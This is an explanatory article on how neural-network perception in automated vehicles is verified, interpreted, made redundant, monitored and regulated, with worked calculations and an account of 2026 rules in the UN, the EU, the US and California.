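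A network can be in the competition without any team having proved anything about it. VGG16 is by far the largest image classifier there, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Because transformers are now common in perception, they are a better guide to the gap than VGG16.

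The competition also includes a simplified version of the YOLO object detector. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A high-definition camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. The property being verified holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

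Verifiers do produce many results on smaller networks. In the main track of the 2025 competition, which left out VGG16, the best tool settled 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082.

But verifiers can contain bugs. Kaulen and colleagues found that, under the strictest check, three of the seven tools reported at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Rounding can also make the same input violate a property on one processor but not on another. For 2026, the organisers therefore checked every counterexample with the same software. A carmaker would also have to show that a proof still holds on the chip in its cars.

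The proofs cover very small changes. One set of problems in the competition concerns camera movement, which is closer to what happens on the road than independent changes to each pixel. It allows movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 miles per hour travels in less than half a microsecond.

A proof about a network alone also doesn't show what the car will do next. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al.) reports on a separate competition for systems controlled by a network whose outputs affect its later inputs.

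### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian"

However powerful a verifier is, it needs a statement to prove. Engineers can write useful statements for the aircraft networks because the five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. "The other aircraft is distant and slow" translates to a range of values for some of those inputs, and the proof can cover every case in that range.

A full specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define every image that contains a pedestrian as a condition on two million pixels. The condition would have to cover people in wheelchairs, people behind cars and people carrying mattresses. Anyone who could write it could use it as the detector. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from one labelled image and assuming that the label stays correct under tiny changes. The resulting guarantee covers only images very close to the test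 images, so it doesn't extend to a new pedestrian.

One workaround is to use a second network in place of the missing definition. In another VNN-COMP problem, this network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier then tries to prove that the perception network's distance estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator for every image within a range of these numbers. This covers changes that matter to a driver but, as with simulators, leaves out any vehicle that the generator cannot produce.

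### Performance or explanation

If neither proof nor test mileage can show whether a system is safe before release, regulators and the public have to decide what other evidence to accept. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in 2018 that regulators should not require AI systems to explain how they work. He argued that people cannot explain how they recognise things either, and that they make up a story when pressed. He would judge a self-driving car by its results, such as whether it is likely to kill fewer people than a human driver.

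Medicine offers some support for this view. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But a drug's formula stays the same after its trial, whereas a company can change a car's software every few weeks.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the network exactly, because if it did, it could replace the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and its readers do not know which cases those are. She prefers models that people can follow from the start, and disputes the common belief that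 these must be less accurate.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, where short lists of rules can do as well as complicated models. Interpretable models are harder to build for images. Rudin and colleagues built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, and their accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. People can see which parts are being compared, but the network still measures similarity with a learned function of pixels. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such a network can treat two patches as similar when people see no resemblance.

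Hinton is right that what matters is fewer deaths, and an understandable detector that misses more pedestrians would be a worse choice. But his comparison with people leaves out why a short driving test works for them. Human vision is familiar and works similarly in different people, so an examiner can assume that a candidate who recognises pedestrians on a sunny day will also recognise them in the rain. Two networks with equal scores can differ greatly in bad weather, so a network needs a much longer test. The mileage calculation shows that testing performance alone may take too long to finish before release. This is a practical argument for Rudin's side, because knowing which cues a network uses could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

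### What interpretability methods can show

Whether that argument succeeds depends on how well people can find out what a vision network uses. The most common tool is a heat map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's answer. If the brightest area is the paving rather than the pedestrian, engineers have reason to suspect a shortcut. But a heat map doesn't show what information the network takes from those pixels. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

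Some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Maps from some methods changed, as they should, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, stayed nearly the same and mostly showed edges in the image.

Other methods examine units inside the network, for example by generating the image that activates a unit most. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that these images showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the units responded to ordinary photographs. Larger networks have not made units easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people were no better at predicting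 which images would activate a unit in modern networks than in one from 2014.

Experiments on a network give stronger evidence of which cues it depends on than visualizations do. Engineers can replace the paving behind a pedestrian with asphalt, or switch off an internal feature, and count how many more pedestrians the detector misses. If the count rises sharply, the detector depends on that cue in the images they tested. If it doesn't, they have ruled out that cue, but the detector may depend on others they have not thought of.

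Finding an unsuspected shortcut is much harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks with deliberate shortcuts to test whether explanation methods would expose them. They report that the methods they tested mostly failed when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Pomerleau could find ALVINN's reliance on the grass verge in its weights because the network had only four hidden units and the van's swerve at the bridge had given him a reason to look.

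## How vehicles are engineered and regulated around a learned component

No test, proof or inspection finds every perception error before release. Engineers therefore design the rest of the vehicle so that one error need not cause a crash, and regulators increasingly require companies to explain why they consider that design safe enough.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means giving a car more than one way to detect the same object. Suppose a car has two channels, each with its own sensor and network, and brakes if either one reports something ahead. Each channel misses 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same object is

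0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that also makes the other channel miss. The joint rate becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, and shared causes account for 99% of it. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. As long as it stays at a tenth, making each channel ten times better makes the pair only ten times better, rather than a hundred times. A third channel does nothing about a cause that affects all three.

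Two networks trained on similar data share many causes of error. If no recording contains a pedestrian carrying a mattress, both lack that example. If annotators overlooked people in deep shadow, both learned from those omissions. They may also have picked up the same shortcut. Using different sensors reduces the overlap but does not remove it. Cameras and lidar both depend on light, so dense fog weakens both, while radar's longer waves pass through it. Some developers also use one sensor's detections to label another sensor's data, which can pass on the first sensor's omissions. Two good channels may still feed a single tracker, like the one in Tempe that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

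Checking independence also takes a lot of data. Showing directly that the two channels jointly miss fewer than one object in a million takes about 3 million objects without a joint miss, by the zero-event formula. Showing that each channel misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 objects without a miss. A company that multiplies the two per-channel rates avoids nearly all the testing, but it assumes the independence it needed to establish.

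More channels can mean more false alarms, because a car that brakes when either of two channels calls for it will respond to false alarms from both. Requiring both channels to agree avoids this but nearly doubles the miss rate of a single channel, to about 2 in 1,000. If the car has three independent channels and brakes when any two call for it, the miss rate is about 3 in a million, and a false alarm from only one channel has no effect.

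### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only design point out that people drive mainly by sight, on roads designed for human vision. Drivers recognise signs, traffic lights and brake lights by colour and shape, which radar cannot register. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can fit them to millions of cars and collect images of rare scenes from all of them.

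Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which one to rely on when their readings conflict. This choice is difficult because a metal bridge over the road can return a radar echo much like that of a stopped lorry. A car that brakes for every such echo will brake for bridges, but it may hit a lorry if it ignores them all.

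Supporters of combining several types of sensor reply that a camera has to infer distance, whereas lidar measures it by timing a light pulse's return. In a single image, a child 1.2 metres tall who is 42 metres away looks as tall as an adult of 1.7 metres who is 60 metres away. A network can use other clues, such as where the feet touch the road, but it must first learn to use them. Lidar also works in complete darkness, and radar measures relative speed directly.

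Tesla is addressing glare partly through an update called direct photon counting, which is meant to use the camera's raw readings instead of a processed picture. In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks how much the update reduces the effects of glare and whether it would have helped in each crash under investigation. It also asks for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021. Better processing may recover detail from an overexposed image but cannot recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

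Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash records cannot settle the dispute, because the companies differ in much more than their sensors. Individual failures are more informative. Uber's test car carried lidar and radar and detected the pedestrian early, but misjudged what she was. Waymo's cars have driven into chains and closed lanes despite all their sensors. Extra sensors help a car detect things much more than they help it interpret them. In the nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility, however, the difficulty was detection, so those are the crashes where a different kind of sensor would have had the best chance of helping.

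The case for a second kind of sensor is strongest in a car without a driver, where no human supervisor can back up the camera. Even a supervisor can fail at the same time as the camera, since low sun that blinds a camera often dazzles the driver.

### Monitors that check the perception output

A monitor is a separate, usually simpler program that checks the list of detected objects before the planner uses it. Some checks use geometry. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person who appears 170 pixels tall at a distance of 20 metres is 170 × 20 / 2,000 = 1.7 metres tall. If the detector places the same person at 60 metres, the same calculation gives a height of 5.1 metres, so the distance must be wrong. Other checks use time. A pedestrian in open view cannot vanish between two frames, so the monitor can keep the pedestrian on the list until the sensors confirm that the space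 is empty.

Pavlitska and colleagues count implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, as a separate weakness because networks can report them with high confidence. Geometric checks expose these errors well but do little to help with missed objects, because an empty road is plausible. To catch a miss, the monitor needs separate evidence, such as lidar points above a stretch of road that the object detector reports as clear. It can also use a detector for unfamiliar inputs, though frequent false alarms limit how strongly the car can react. A monitor of this kind is another redundant channel, with the same risk that a shared cause makes several channels fail together.

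### Rule-based limits on planning

Other safeguards restrict what the planner may do, whatever a network proposes. In 2017 three researchers at the supplier Mobileye, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, published a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its minimum following distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the automated car's speed, v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The rule assumes the worst on both sides. The automated car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking it promises to apply, while the car ahead brakes at b_max, the hardest it can.

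For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the automated car keeps this distance and the assumptions hold, it can stop behind the car ahead however suddenly that car brakes.

The guarantee applies to the true positions and speeds, but the car has only its perception system's estimates. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second and the system reports 20, the car keeps a distance of 40 metres when it should keep about 51. If the car ahead has stopped, the correct distance is 65 metres. If the detector misses the car ahead, the formula has no v_f and sets no minimum distance. The braking figures are also assumptions, and an icy road can make a b_min of 4 impossible. Cautious values are safer but leave long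 gaps that other drivers move into.

### Smaller domains, fallback stops and remote help

Restricting the operational design domain reduces the demands on perception. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, which few companies could promise on a city street. The manufacturer declares the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size on the route, for example behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. At 30 kilometres per hour, moderate braking stops the car in about 7 metres, so the detector only has to work at short range.

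Restricting a car to certain conditions works only if the car can detect when those conditions have changed. A camera that cannot see through fog may also fail to detect the fog, which was the suspected defect in Tesla's system. Weather reports and maps depend less on the cameras, and Waymo used both to keep its cars off roads likely to flood.

When a car cannot continue safely, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually a gradual stop. European rules call the end state a minimal risk condition. But stopping on a freeway or a level crossing carries its own risks, and the fallback still depends on perception. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

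A stopped car can contact a remote assistant for help with an unclear situation. Remote help is too slow for emergencies, because a car at 40 miles per hour travels 18 metres in each second the assistant spends deciding. The assistant also sees the street through the car's sensors, and can be wrong, as in the Austin school-bus case. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that California has required companies since July 1, 2026 to maintain a dedicated emergency-response line, so that police and firefighters can reach someone responsible for a stranded or obstructing car.

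### From a field incident to new training data

The last safeguard applies after something has gone wrong. Engineers reproduce the incident in a simulator, search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, have them labelled and retrain the network. They then run regression tests and usually release the new version to part of the fleet first.

The public bears the risk while a company repairs a fault. Suppose a fault appears once per million miles in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If the repair takes six weeks, the fault will appear about 24 more times. The company can reduce this number immediately by restricting where its cars drive until the repair has passed its tests. Repairs also depend on the company noticing incidents, which is harder when there is no collision.

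### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and whether anyone could prevent the harm. These three ratings determine a level from A to D. A potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation, with nobody able to intervene, gets a D. The target at level D is less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers may divide a level D requirement between two components that each meet level B, but only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent.

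A network can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise without a fault. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, and change the design or restrict the system's use. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has identified yet, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

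Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for machine learning in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance. Its recommended measures include redundancy, robustness tests and altered copies of the training images. UL 4600, an American standard, concerns the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It requires companies to justify their claims about matters such as adversarial examples, but lets them choose and defend a minimum level of performance. In their comparison of the four standards, only UL 4600 touches on all five weaknesses they studied (generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness). They conclude that the standards together still do not cover these weaknesses fully.

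### One requirement, from hazard to evidence

Pavlitska and colleagues address the hazard that a network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions by setting a goal of reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. Engineers cannot test this goal until they express it in numbers. The table shows an example for pedestrians at night, with invented figures.

| Step | Result |
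|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road and hits them |
| Acceptable rate | 1 such collision per 100 million night miles |
| Encounters | 1 pedestrian in the car's path per 1,000 night miles |
| Limit for the whole system | 1 miss per 100,000 encounters |
| Limit for each of two channels | 1 miss per 10,000 encounters, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
| Definition of a miss | No report by the time the car is 50 metres away |

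The distance comes from the braking calculation. At 40 miles per hour, the car travels 9 metres in a half-second response time and needs another 40 metres to stop on a wet road.

Testers need about 30,000 independent night encounters without a miss to support the limit for one channel with 95% confidence. Collecting these encounters on public roads would take 30 million night miles, so testers would combine recorded drives with dummies on a test track and simulated scenes, and would have to justify treating these as equivalent. Checking the limit for the whole system directly would take ten times as many encounters. The company would more likely rely on an analysis of shared causes, which makes the assumed figure of one tenth one of the weakest points in the argument.

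The labels also have to be accurate enough. If annotators overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in dark images, a test against their labels cannot support a claim that the system misses only 1 in 10,000. Because the limit is an average, the company needs separate limits for small groups, such as people in wheelchairs, and enough examples to test each one.

The safety case links these results to the original hazard and records the assumptions behind them. Some of those assumptions can become false after release. In a city where pedestrians enter the car's path once every 200 miles driven at night, the same detector would cause five times as many collisions per mile, so the company has to keep measuring how often pedestrians enter the car's path.

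### International rules

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods, provide evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, include a device that records safety-relevant data, and monitor the system after release. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the approach centres on a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

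The texts do not prescribe sensors. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), written for the parts suppliers' association CLEPA, calls the framework "strictly technology-neutral". A camera-only car can therefore comply if its maker can support the argument that it is safe. A June amendment proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, including any redundancy or diversity of systems.

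The two texts have different legal effects. One is a Global Technical Regulation, approved by consensus by the EU and countries including the United States and China. It gives them a common text to bring into their own law, but does not bind carmakers by itself. The other is a UN Regulation, and countries that apply it recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The UN Regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties do.

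CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* notes that neither text covers driver-assistance systems, so software that needs a human supervisor, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), falls outside them. Basic definitions also remain open. In a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, experts considered adding animals to the definition of "other road user", and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as a beginning, not as proof that the technology works.

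### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, robustness and human oversight, but most of them do not apply directly to vehicles. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in certain listed products, including cars. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the Act's technical requirements affect cars indirectly, because lawmakers must take them into account when writing vehicle rules.

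The amendment also redefined a "safety component" to include any component whose failure endangers people or property. A pedestrian detector clearly qualifies, but software that only adjusts the seats for comfort normally would not. For vehicles, though, the practical requirements still come mainly from type-approval law, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

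Since 2022 the EU has allowed driverless vehicles for certain uses, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year. Under that limit, a company would need three years to register a fleet of one type as large as Waymo's 4,488 cars. In March 2026 the European Commission began lifting the limit, first for valet parking. In November, European Parliament committees backed mutual recognition of national permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. Parliament expected to vote on its negotiating position in December.

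### Federal and California rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a new model beforehand. The standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and include no driving test for automated systems. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and press for a safety recall.

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is a test of this approach. In September, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on a judgement that certain standards do not apply to a vehicle without those controls. The inquiry concerns compliance with equipment standards, so even a favourable outcome would not show that the car's perception is reliable.

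California requires permits for autonomous vehicles, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. According to Automotive Fleet, each stage requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the rules also require a structured safety case. Police can now issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's utilities commission, whose requirements have not changed, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

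The mileage minimum is weak evidence by itself. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate about 16 times the human rate in RAND's figures, which include unreported crashes. The argument for safety before deployment therefore has to rest mostly on the safety case. After deployment, California can also withdraw permission for part of the domain, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways.

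### Aviation as a stricter comparison

Regulators require that any failure that would destroy a large aeroplane be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. The US has 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about 330 per billion hours for a car averaging 30 miles per hour. The two figures measure different things, because the aviation limit applies to each type of failure separately, but they show how much stronger the evidence for an aircraft component has to be.

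The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends this approach to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist a pilot or work alongside one, and leaves more independent systems for later guidance. Applicants must describe the operating conditions in measurable terms, show that their data cover those conditions, and freeze the trained network before approval. They must also give quantified bounds on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, bounds based on compression are usually too loose for this, so applicants would depend mainly on independent test data.

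Aircraft are an easier case in some respects, because trained crews operate them in controlled airspace and they encounter fewer kinds of object than cars do on a city street. The stricter process would also delay fixes. Waymo installed its first school-bus update across the whole fleet in less than two weeks. Under a process like EASA's, a retrained network would need new evidence before it could enter service. Reviewers would have a better chance of catching a new fault, but vehicles would stay on the road with the old fault for longer.
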